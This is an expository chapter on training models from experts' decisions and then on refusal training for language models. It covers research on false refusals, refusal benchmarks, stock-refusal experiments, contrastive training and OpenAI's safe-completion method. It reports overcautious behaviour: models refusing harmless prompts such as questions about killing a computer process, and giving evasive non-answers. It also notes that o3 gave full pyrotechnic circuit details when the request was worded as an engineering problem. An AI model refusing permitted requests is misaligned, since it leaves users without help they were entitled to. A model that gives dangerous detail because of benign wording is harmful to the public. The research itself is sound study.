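A lender's model trained this way estimates P(d = 1 | x), the chance that a loan officer would approve an applicant with a given file, instead of P(y = 1 | x), the chance that the applicant would repay. If the officers are good, the two probabilities may rank applicants similarly, but the training doesn't ensure it. At the invented bank, the officer approved 100 of the 500 applicants with short credit histories, or 20%. If the bank followed whichever decision the model rated more likely, it would refuse all 500, including the 100 the officer approved.

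### Why copying might work

The argument for copying experts' past decisions has three premises: experts know things that the data omit, their mistakes are random, and averaging many decisions removes random mistakes. If all three are true, a model of the average decision keeps the experts' knowledge without their mistakes.

Experts often know more than the file contains, but a model can recover only part of that knowledge from their decisions. It can learn patterns, for example that officers approve fewer people from a trade whose members tend to interview badly, but not what an officer noticed in one interview. It can also learn how experts treat cases that never have a recorded outcome, since the experts decided those too.

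Averaging helps a great deal when mistakes are independent. Suppose three reviewers judge every case and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five reviewers, that would fall to 5.8%. But if the three learned the same wrong rule from the same manual, they may all be wrong about the same 20% of cases. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time too, and because the votes are unanimous, nothing in the record points to a problem. In a mixed case, all three are wrong about the same 10% of cases and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest, so each is still wrong 20% of the time overall. The majority is wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding reviewers with the same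 misconception could not bring that below 10%.

Most files hold only one decision per case, so a model averages over similar cases decided by different people, which alone doesn't make it better than they are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model can't beat the best expert if it gives each answer as often as the experts did, at least when all the experts face the same mix of questions. If 80% of reviewers get a case right, such a model gets it right 80% of the time. To do better, it has to give the most common answer every time, which amounts to a majority vote.

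Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games between people whose ratings were below a set limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose the most likely move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players, and the researchers link such failures to less varied data.

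When a question has many possible answers, averaging can give correct answers even if each expert knows very little. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers differed while their right answers matched. Reviewers who can only approve or refuse all give the same answer when they are wrong about a case. If they are wrong about some kind of case more than half the time, the majority decision will usually be wrong too.

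Abreu and colleagues also note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because better-informed people then write more of the text on each subject. Decision records protect less against shared misconceptions, because a loan officer or moderator usually has to decide whatever case comes next.

### A model of the judges' own decisions

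The New York bail data can be used to test copying of judges' decisions against real outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict whether judges would release a defendant, using only the case file and nothing about what defendants did afterwards. They then applied contraction, starting with the defendants the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. The table compares the results with the extra detentions made by the second most lenient group of judges.

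| How the extra defendants are chosen | Fall in failures to appear with 6.6 points more detention | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| By the judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| By a model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| By a model of defendants' risk | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model that copied the judges did better than they did, an effect Robyn Dawes called "judgmental bootstrapping" in 1971. The judges had both the file and what they saw in the courtroom, while the model had only the file. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual response to a given file, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, must therefore have made their choices worse on average.

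The model had learned from many judges, so it might have outperformed them only because pooled judgments tend to be better than individual ones. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also outperformed the actual judges. Much of the noise therefore seems to come from each judge's own decisions, not only from differences between strict and lenient judges. Models that predicted judges' decisions had the same advantage in the study's national data.

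Copying the judges' decisions removed only part of their error. The model of decisions closed about a third of the gap between the judges and the risk model on one measure in the table, and half on the other. The remaining gap includes whatever judges as a group get wrong about the file, and perhaps some choices that served aims other than preventing missed court dates. Among the riskiest fifth of defendants, the model of decisions predicted a high chance of jail for some and a low chance for others. Because it saw only recorded facts, these differences reflect how judges usually respond to those facts. A court that adopted this model would keep releasing high-risk defendants whose files judges tend to find reassuring.

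### Passing on a bias and reversing it

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that whether a model trained on the records of biased decision-makers shares their bias depends on the label. In the paper's main example, police officers search pedestrians for contraband. An officer judges each pedestrian's risk from recorded facts, such as age and location, and from behaviour that nobody records, then searches anyone whose risk seems to exceed a threshold. A biased officer sets a lower threshold for one group.

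Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have identical files. In each group, 200 people behave suspiciously, and 80 of them carry contraband. Of the other 800, 40 carry contraband, so the true rate is 12% in both groups. Officers search only the suspicious people in group A but search everyone in group B.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Group rated riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
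| Contraband, among people searched | 80 of 200, or 40% | 120 of 1,000, or 12% | A |
| Whether officers searched | 200 of 1,000, or 20% | 1,000 of 1,000, or 100% | B |
| Contraband, counting the unsearched as carrying none | 80 of 1,000, or 8% | 120 of 1,000, or 12% | B |

Officers searched everyone in group B but only unusually suspicious people in group A, so a model trained on the search results reverses the officers' bias. A model trained on the decision to search inherits the bias directly. Counting unsearched people as innocent also passes it on, because officers found a larger share of the contraband carried by the group they searched more.

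Rambachan and Roth prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As the threshold for group B falls, officers search more people with lower and lower risk, so the rate of contraband among those searched never rises. The share of the group that is searched never falls, and neither does the share that is searched and found with contraband.

The reversal also occurs when bias leads to fewer labels, as it did for the women held to a stricter standard in the earlier loan example. By the same logic, a model trained on outcomes would rate a group lower if its members had been accepted under a more lenient standard.

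A reversal does not make a model accurate or fair. In the search example, the model favours group B only because it overestimates the risk in group A more than threefold. In hiring, as a model's predictions for a group that employers disfavour become more favourable, the predictions also become less accurate.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as unrecorded, then selectively deleted searches to create different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two kinds of model placed more. Because the researchers created the bias, the test confirms the direction of the effect but not its size in real policing.

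The theory assumes that officers honestly report what they find and differ only in their thresholds. It also assumes that the model knows each person's race. If the law forbids that, the effect can reverse, depending on which group's typical file the additional people searched resemble.

### Correcting for untested patients

Medical datasets that mark untested patients as healthy have the same flaw as a police file that counts unsearched people as innocent. Chang and Wiens developed a correction based on expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to them. It works as follows:

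1. Train a model of illness on tested patients only. Train another model to estimate t, each patient's chance of getting a test, from the file and the patient's group.
2. Give each tested patient their actual result as a label, and each untested patient the first model's current estimate of their chance of illness. Call this label q.
3. Retrain the model of illness so that its new predictions, p, make the following quantity as small as possible across all patients, where L measures the mismatch between a label and a prediction:

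 L(q, p) + q × L(recorded diagnosis, p × t)

4. Return to the second step, and stop when the estimates settle.

The second term accounts for a diagnosis being recorded only if the patient is ill and a doctor orders a test. For an untested patient with p at 50%, the mismatch is 0.60 if doctors test 90% of similar patients, but only 0.05 if they test 10%. Training therefore lowers the estimate sharply for untested patients in groups that doctors usually test, and very little for those in groups they rarely test. This offsets the way the original labels tend to make rarely tested groups look healthy.

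In simulations where one group was tested twice as often as the other, the new method had a median ranking score of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model trained on the original labels unchanged. A model trained only on tested patients scored higher, at 0.815, but its score fell as low as 0.623 when Chang and Wiens varied the pattern of illness, while the new method's score never fell below 0.768. The new method also came closer to ranking both groups equally well.

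In a second experiment, on hospital records of sepsis, the method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Chang and Wiens simulated the testing decisions in both experiments, so neither shows how well the method works when doctors act on facts missing from the file. The method assumes that patients with the same file are equally likely to be ill whether or not a doctor tests them. That assumption appears to be false for the emergency patients in Schubert and colleagues' heart study.

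If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, t is zero and the second term doesn't affect the prediction, so the model keeps its initial extrapolation from other patients.

### Copying experts only where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training a model on experts' decisions where the experts are consistent, which could fill such gaps. Contraction, by contrast, uses disagreement among judges to test a model.

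The difficulty is that most files contain one expert's decision per case, so agreement has to be inferred. A prediction that a case has a 95% chance of refusal may mean that all the experts would refuse it, or that one very strict expert handles all such cases. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, distinguish the two in these steps:

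1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and select the cases where it is at least 95% sure.
2. Estimate how each of those predictions would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more in training. Discard any prediction that depends mainly on one expert or a few.
3. Label the remaining cases with the experts' decision and all others with the observed outcome.
4. Train the final model on the combined labels.

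Unrecorded information matters less here than usual. When the file alone predicts a decision with near certainty, the experts can't be relying much on anything outside it.

The researchers tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts. They assumed that patients needed priority if they were later admitted to hospital, were in severe pain, or were over 65. Training on hospital admissions alone gave a ranking score of 0.796. Training on the experts' decisions alone gave between 0.425 and 0.547, depending on the mistakes the experts made. The combined labels gave about 0.86 whichever mistakes the experts made, because the experts were consistent about the patients they understood and inconsistent about the others.

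The next simulations made the experts biased against women.

| Experts' behaviour | Admissions alone | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method gives some protection against a prejudice that only some experts hold, but none against one that they all apply consistently. If every expert turns away every woman, the refusals look the same as confident expertise, and the method treats them as correct answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues state that nobody can test from the decisions alone whether experts agree because of knowledge or because of a shared mistake.

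One suggested check is to compare how often the model selects each group before and after adding the experts' labels. The gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points in the failed case and by 10 to 21 points in the other three. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the experts had corrected a bias in the recorded outcomes.

Even unbiased agreement may not reflect expertise. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million US asylum decisions, suggests that when a ruling can be predicted before the hearing, the judge may be indifferent to the facts. A method that rates rulings by their consistency would treat these as more reliable.

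Experts' decisions can also help when the recorded outcome is too narrow. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate. The county's software predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, although many children at risk need other kinds of help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a model of the workers' decisions was better than the removal model at identifying cases where a social worker later confirmed the report or offered services, but worse at predicting removals. A model trained on the combined labels was also better than the removal model at identifying both kinds of case, and it predicted removals about as well. The researchers could check these results only on calls that workers had chosen to investigate.

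### Labels with no outcome behind them

A loan officer's refusal is right or wrong, at least in principle, depending on whether the applicant would have repaid. No later event can confirm or refute a judgement that a comment is offensive. A model trained on such judgements learns the standards of whoever made them.

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by about ten paid online workers. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with one another slightly less. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on an equal mix, then tested each on new comments rated by men, by women or by both.

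The classifiers picked up some of their raters' standards. The words most strongly associated with offence generally carried more weight in the classifiers trained on men's ratings, which fits the men's harsher scores. But the effect on performance was small. Classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men had found toxic and 42% of those that women had. For classifiers trained on women's ratings, the figures were 47% and 43%.

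All the classifiers reproduced men's judgements of toxicity better than women's, whichever group had trained them. The figures reported by Binns and colleagues show that the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic. The paper describes the problem as more false alarms on speech that women found acceptable, but its figures show no such difference in false alarms. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because the data made it easy to draw balanced samples, and they do not claim that the results hold for men and women in general.

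Their broader argument, that no classifier of offensive speech can be neutral, also undermines the premise that experts' mistakes are random. Suppose 70% of a community finds a certain kind of joke acceptable and 30% finds it offensive. A model that gives the most common answer will allow every such joke, because averaging removes the minority's standard as if it were noise. If the platform had hired most of its raters from the minority, the model would remove all of these jokes.

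Binns and colleagues add that standards of acceptable speech become stricter or looser over time. A community may decide to allow posts it used to remove, but a filter trained on its old decisions will keep removing them until someone changes the labels.

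## Refusals as training targets for language models

A chatbot's refusal is also a training label that no later outcome can confirm or refute. When developers train a chatbot not to explain how to pick a lock, they rely on somebody's judgement that an answer would do harm. Even when that judgement is sound, the model can learn the wrong lesson from it. Models trained to refuse requests for help with killing people have also refused to explain how to kill a computer process. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request a false refusal.

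### How refusals enter training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Most refusal training happens at this later stage.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers pair harmful prompts with written refusals, mix them with ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model to make this quantity small:

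loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer. If the example starts with "Sorry" and the model gives that word a 1% chance, the word adds 4.6 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the example, so a model gets no credit for a good answer where the example refuses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

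Human ratings can teach a model to refuse even if nobody writes a refusal. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A refusal that scores two points more than an answer should win 88% of the time. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which makes the chatbot more likely to write whatever scores well. If raters tend to prefer refusals on some subject, the chatbot will refuse more on that subject.

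Developers can also compute the reward from written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train its o1 and o3 models. A model receives a prompt together with the safety rules for that kind of request, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model checks the answers against the rules and discards unsafe ones. Developers fine-tune on the remaining examples with the rules deleted from the prompts, so that the model learns to apply them from memory. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward depends on whether the model was right to refuse.

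### What developers can see that lenders cannot

A developer chooses its prompts, whereas a bank can't choose who applies for a loan. The developer can include as many harmless questions about killing weeds as it likes, and it can have a model write both a refusal and a full answer to the same question. It therefore largely controls overlap, which bail law and lending cut-offs often prevent.

A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repaid, but a language model's developer seldom learns what a user did with an answer, so harm is much harder to observe than default. Raters have to judge from the text how dangerous an answer is, and averaging their judgements does not remove a mistake they all share.

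### How a word comes to stand for an intention

Suppose a training set has 100 prompts containing the word "kill", all of which ask for help hurting someone and are answered with a refusal. A chatbot could fit all of these examples by learning to refuse any prompt containing "kill", or by learning to refuse requests for help hurting someone. Users then send the finished chatbot 1,000 prompts containing the word, of which 20 ask for help hurting someone and 980 are about weeds, bacteria or computer processes. If it learned the first rule, it would refuse all 980 harmless prompts, whereas with the second it would refuse none of them.

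Another 10,000 refusals of the same kind would not help the model learn which rule to follow, just as 100,000 loan applications did not show how refused applicants would have behaved. Ten harmless questions with proper answers would be evidence against the first rule. But the developer would need to think of "shoot", "steal" and every other word with the same problem. Training a model to answer some harmless prompts also doesn't reliably stop it from refusing others.

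Lu and colleagues explain why refusals spread. Training a model to refuse a prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

change in P(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

The score, K, is calculated from the model's gradients, which are the directions in which training would move its internal settings. If two prompts would move the settings in similar directions, K is high, and training on one prompt also changes how the model responds to the other. Suppose the model is trained to refuse one harmful prompt, and K is 1 for a second harmful prompt, 0.8 for a harmless question containing "kill" and 0.1 for a request for a recipe. A training step that makes the model 5 percentage points more likely to refuse the second harmful prompt also makes it 4 points more likely to refuse the harmless question and half a point more likely to refuse the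 recipe request.

The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the first two groups was high throughout safety training. As the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, its chance of refusing ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form, also rose, reaching about 10%. This figure may overstate the effect because it is the total probability of a list of typical refusal openings, including "No," which can also begin a good answer.

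### False refusal and its benchmarks

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported that their model had become evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The following year, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, showed that adding a small set of refusals to fine-tuning data made open models much safer without harming their general abilities. It also showed that the safer models sometimes refused harmless requests.

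Lu and colleagues repeated that experiment on newer models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, then responded safely to 93% of harmful prompts, but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, responded safely to 95% and refused 34%.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Later benchmarks are larger because language models write their prompts. OKTest has 300 prompts, OR-Bench 1,319 and PHTest 3,269. All four benchmarks consist of prompts expected to trigger refusals, so a 34% refusal rate on XSTest does not mean that a model refuses 34% of everyday requests.

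The result also depends on how a study identifies refusals. Some studies search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a model can withhold an answer without using them, for example by responding to a question about football with general advice on safety. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, graded one model's responses to OKTest in four ways. The measured compliance rate was 58% when human readers graded the responses, 60% with a language model told to look for such evasions, 68% with a widely used classifier, and 75% with a language model given looser instructions.

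Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open models on routine tasks such as rating how offensive a text is. The prompts told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a woman. Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) refused 87.4% of requests to rate offensiveness, Llama 3 (8 billion) refused 23.5%, and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) refused 0.1%. Refusal rates also fell across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, but they rose for Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for the first generation (7 billion) to 13.2% for the second (9 billion).

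Nearly all of that last model's refusals disappeared when the researchers removed the description of a person from the prompt. The task and the text to rate stayed the same, so the mention of an identity must have triggered the refusals. Across all the models, the refusal rate for rating politeness and offensiveness varied with the identity described. It was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study counted refusals by their opening phrases, so its figures are better evidence of what triggers false refusals than of how often today's chatbots produce them.

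### Separating the refusal from the reason

A typical written refusal has two parts: a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim tested which part causes false refusals. They took four base models, meaning models that had not yet had any training as assistants, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data. The harmful prompts stayed the same throughout. Only the example responses changed:

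- the stock sentence alone
- the stock sentence followed by the reasons
- the reasons alone
- the reasons alone, rewritten to name the action the user had asked about

In the last version, the response to a prompt about making counterfeit money says that "counterfeiting money" is illegal, instead of using a vaguer phrase such as "this kind of behavior." A model trained only on reasons still turns down harmful requests, but it does so by responding that the act is dangerous or illegal and leaving out the instructions.

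The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered properly.

| Model | Stock sentence only | Stock sentence and reasons | Reasons only | Reasons naming the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 39% | 71% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56% | 49% | 75% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 44% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 37% | 65% | 72% |

Adding an explanation to a stock refusal helped little, and it made false refusals more common in three of the four models. Deleting the stock sentence and keeping the explanation helped every model a great deal. This is probably because a stock sentence fits any harmful prompt, so a model can learn when to produce it from a few alarming words. To predict an explanation about counterfeiting, however, the model has to recognize what the user wants to do.

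Longer examples do not fully explain the improvement. When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, the models still answered far more harmless prompts than models trained on stock refusals. The order of the results was also the same with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The position of the stock sentence also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60% of the XSTest prompts when the sentence came at the end of the training example and 39% when it came at the beginning. A model writes from left to right, so once it has produced "I'm sorry" it tends to continue with a refusal. Kim and Kim measured the model's uncertainty about its first token using entropy, which is zero when only one token is possible. After training with stock sentences, the model was often close to certain to refuse before it had written anything.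 Its entropy was 0.04 on harmful prompts and 0.25 on XSTest, compared with 1.11 and 0.84 after training with reasons alone.

The researchers also blanked out each word of a prompt in turn to see which had the most influence on that first token, and sorted the results by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. The most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases for the model trained on reasons, but in only 7 for the model trained with stock sentences. For the stock-sentence model, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 48 cases and had little content in the other 24.

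The effect does not require apologetic wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons instead of a refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 71% when trained on the reasons alone. The model had apparently learned to associate a fixed opening with harmful-sounding prompts, whatever the opening said. Rotating among 15 refusal sentences raised the share of prompts it answered from 39% to 55%, but Gemma-2-9B stayed at 44%.

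A final experiment tested single words. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasons alone, but added the stock sentence to the roughly 51 examples whose prompts contained one chosen word. They then gave the model 50 harmless prompts for each of five words.

| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock sentences | Stock sentences tied to this word | Stock sentences tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
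| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Compliance was lowest in every row when the stock sentence was tied to that row's own word, which supports the idea that models learn to refuse particular words. But the effect was uneven. For "kill", it came to three prompts out of 50. For "money", most of the drop occurred whichever word the researchers chose, so something other than the word must have caused most of it.

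### The cost in harmful answers

Kim and Kim used two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, to test whether training on reasons alone led models to help with dangerous requests. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of prompts after training with stock sentences and reasons, 2% after training with reasons alone, and 4% when the reasons named the action. Mistral's figures were 1%, 4% and 6%. Gemma and Qwen stayed at or below 3%.

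The researchers used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the main judge of whether responses were harmful, and repeated the evaluation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The two judges gave different results. The table gives the share of MaliciousInstruct prompts that each model complied with, according to Llama-3.3-70B and then GPT-5.1.

| Model | Stock sentence and reasons | Reasons only | Reasons naming the action |
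|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2%, 0% | 6%, 2% | 5%, 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 8%, 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3%, 1% | 3%, 1% | 5%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2%, 1% | 3%, 1% | 6%, 2% |

Reasons that named the action raised harmful compliance in every model by the first judge's count, but made almost no difference by the second's. No record of actual harm can settle which judge is right. On AdvBench, however, Mistral became 5 percentage points more compliant by both judges' counts when the reasons named the action, so the increase isn't always an artefact of the grading.

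Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare. On four harder sets of harmful prompts, they found no consistent difference between training on reasons alone and training on both reasons and stock sentences. The trade-off looks good for most topics, since Mistral answered 34 more of every 100 harmless XSTest prompts. Whether five more harmful answers in every hundred are acceptable depends on what those answers contain.

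### Contrastive training

Lu and colleagues leave the refusals as they are and change the model before it sees them. Their method adds a stage of contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent two kinds of example differently. It works as follows:

1. Collect 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, from XSTest, and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. The two sets do not consist of matching pairs.
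2. Run the prompts through the model and read off its internal representation of each, a long list of numbers, at a layer about halfway through.
3. Adjust the earlier layers so that prompts from the same set have similar representations and prompts from different sets have dissimilar ones. The hardest pairs to separate receive the strongest push. The later layers stay fixed.
4. Carry out ordinary safety training, with 20,000 normal examples and 1,000 refusals of other harmful prompts.

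The third step should lower K, the score that governs how far a refusal spreads. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, K cannot exceed a limit that depends on how similar the two representations are. Reducing that limit does not guarantee a lower K, but K fell substantially in their measurements on 25 prompts of each kind.

The next table compares ordinary safety training with the two-stage version. The first four columns of figures show the share of harmless prompts answered, and the last shows the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response.

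| Model | Contrastive stage | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 73% | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 98% | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 66% | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 93% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 79% | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 93% | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

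The XSTest results are weak evidence of how the models handle new prompts, because the contrastive stage used the same 250 prompts. The other three benchmarks are a fairer test. The gains on OKTest and PHTest are smaller, between 3 and 11 percentage points, but the two larger models gained 37 and 26 points on OR-Bench, more than on XSTest. However, Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so some prompts counted as answered may have received the kind of evasive reply that Kim and Kim's readers marked as a refusal.

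Simply adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data worked much less well. Llama-3-8B answered 84% of those prompts even after training on them, and its score on OR-Bench stayed at 59%. So harmless examples of the right kind may not be enough if the model already represents them much as it represents harmful ones.

The method lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science knowledge, from 45% to 39%. When another language model compared Llama's ordinary answers with and without the contrastive stage, it chose the answers with that stage 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues expected some loss, because nothing in the contrastive stage preserves the model's existing knowledge. Someone must also decide in advance which prompts are harmful, and the method will separate the prompts that way even if the sorting is wrong.

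### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

Some questions don't belong in either set. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing homework or building a bomb. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use.

Yuan and colleagues found that o3, which had learned to decide whether to refuse based on a prompt's apparent intent, responded inconsistently to requests for the same information. When a prompt asked for the details of an electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge and read like an engineering problem, o3 answered in full. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, it refused outright. The full answer is the reverse of a false refusal, but it arises in much the same way, because the wording of a request can hide danger as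 well as suggest it.

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, judges what the model writes. Fine-tuning first shows the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out restricted detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader then scores each response for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

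r = h × s

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives. The invented scores below show how the rule would treat five responses to a dual-use question.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal in one sentence | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
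| Overview with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A one-sentence refusal is safe but receives very little reward, so training pushes the model toward better answers. OpenAI describes the aim as being as helpful as possible within strict limits, but the last row shows that when the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, enough extra help can make up for a small breach. The limits are strict only if the safety score drops steeply as soon as an answer crosses them.

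OpenAI changed its rules to suit the new method. The old policy on illegal activity required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model judges whether its response would make a harmful act materially easier. A user who asks how thieves steal cars can now get a broad account of well-known methods, but not a working guide.

### How safe-completions performed

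Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the first pair, they trained one version of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini to refuse and another to give safe completions, keeping everything else the same. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model graded the responses.

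In the controlled pair, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that difference may be because GPT-5 Thinking is a more capable model.

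The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the controlled model's score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1, and a response that offers only safety education or general guidance scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point by replacing "I can't help with that" with a paragraph of advice, even if the person asking didn't want advice.

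Human reviewers provide a better check because they did not see OpenAI's rules. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, and three to five people judged each comparison.

| Models compared | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

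The reviewers rated the remaining helpfulness comparisons as ties. They also rated fewer responses as clearly unsafe, with a third fewer in the controlled pair and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. OpenAI ran this study on its own products, but the comparison between the two controlled models is good evidence that a developer can reduce bare refusals without reducing average safety.

### When a firm refusal is the better choice

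An average can hide the cases that matter most. Let p be the chance that the person asking a question would use the answer to do harm, H the damage that would follow, and B the benefit of the answer to someone with a good purpose. Refusing is better than answering in full when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If the damage would be ten times the benefit, the model should refuse once p exceeds about 9%. If it would be a million times the benefit, as it might be with a biological weapon, a chance of one in a million is enough. A false-refusal rate that would be far too high for questions about gardening could therefore be reasonable for questions about growing a dangerous virus. Developers seldom observe p or H, so nobody knows either precisely, and a cautious developer has more reason to make the model refuse when the worst plausible value of H is enormous.

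A partial answer could avoid this choice by keeping much of B while removing most of H, but whether it does depends on the grader. In virology, even a specialist may struggle to tell a general overview from a useful step in a procedure, and a firm refusal doesn't require making that distinction. Several overviews might also add up to a set of instructions. The graders in Yuan and colleagues' method score a prompt and its final response, so they would pass a response that is harmless on its own.

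The evidence on biology is encouraging but incomplete. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled safe-completion model was as safe as the one trained to refuse and about half a point more helpful. Among the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking, graders rated 14.7% as moderately or highly harmful, versus 42.7% for o3. But where one bad answer could be catastrophic, a developer also needs to know how many such answers remain.

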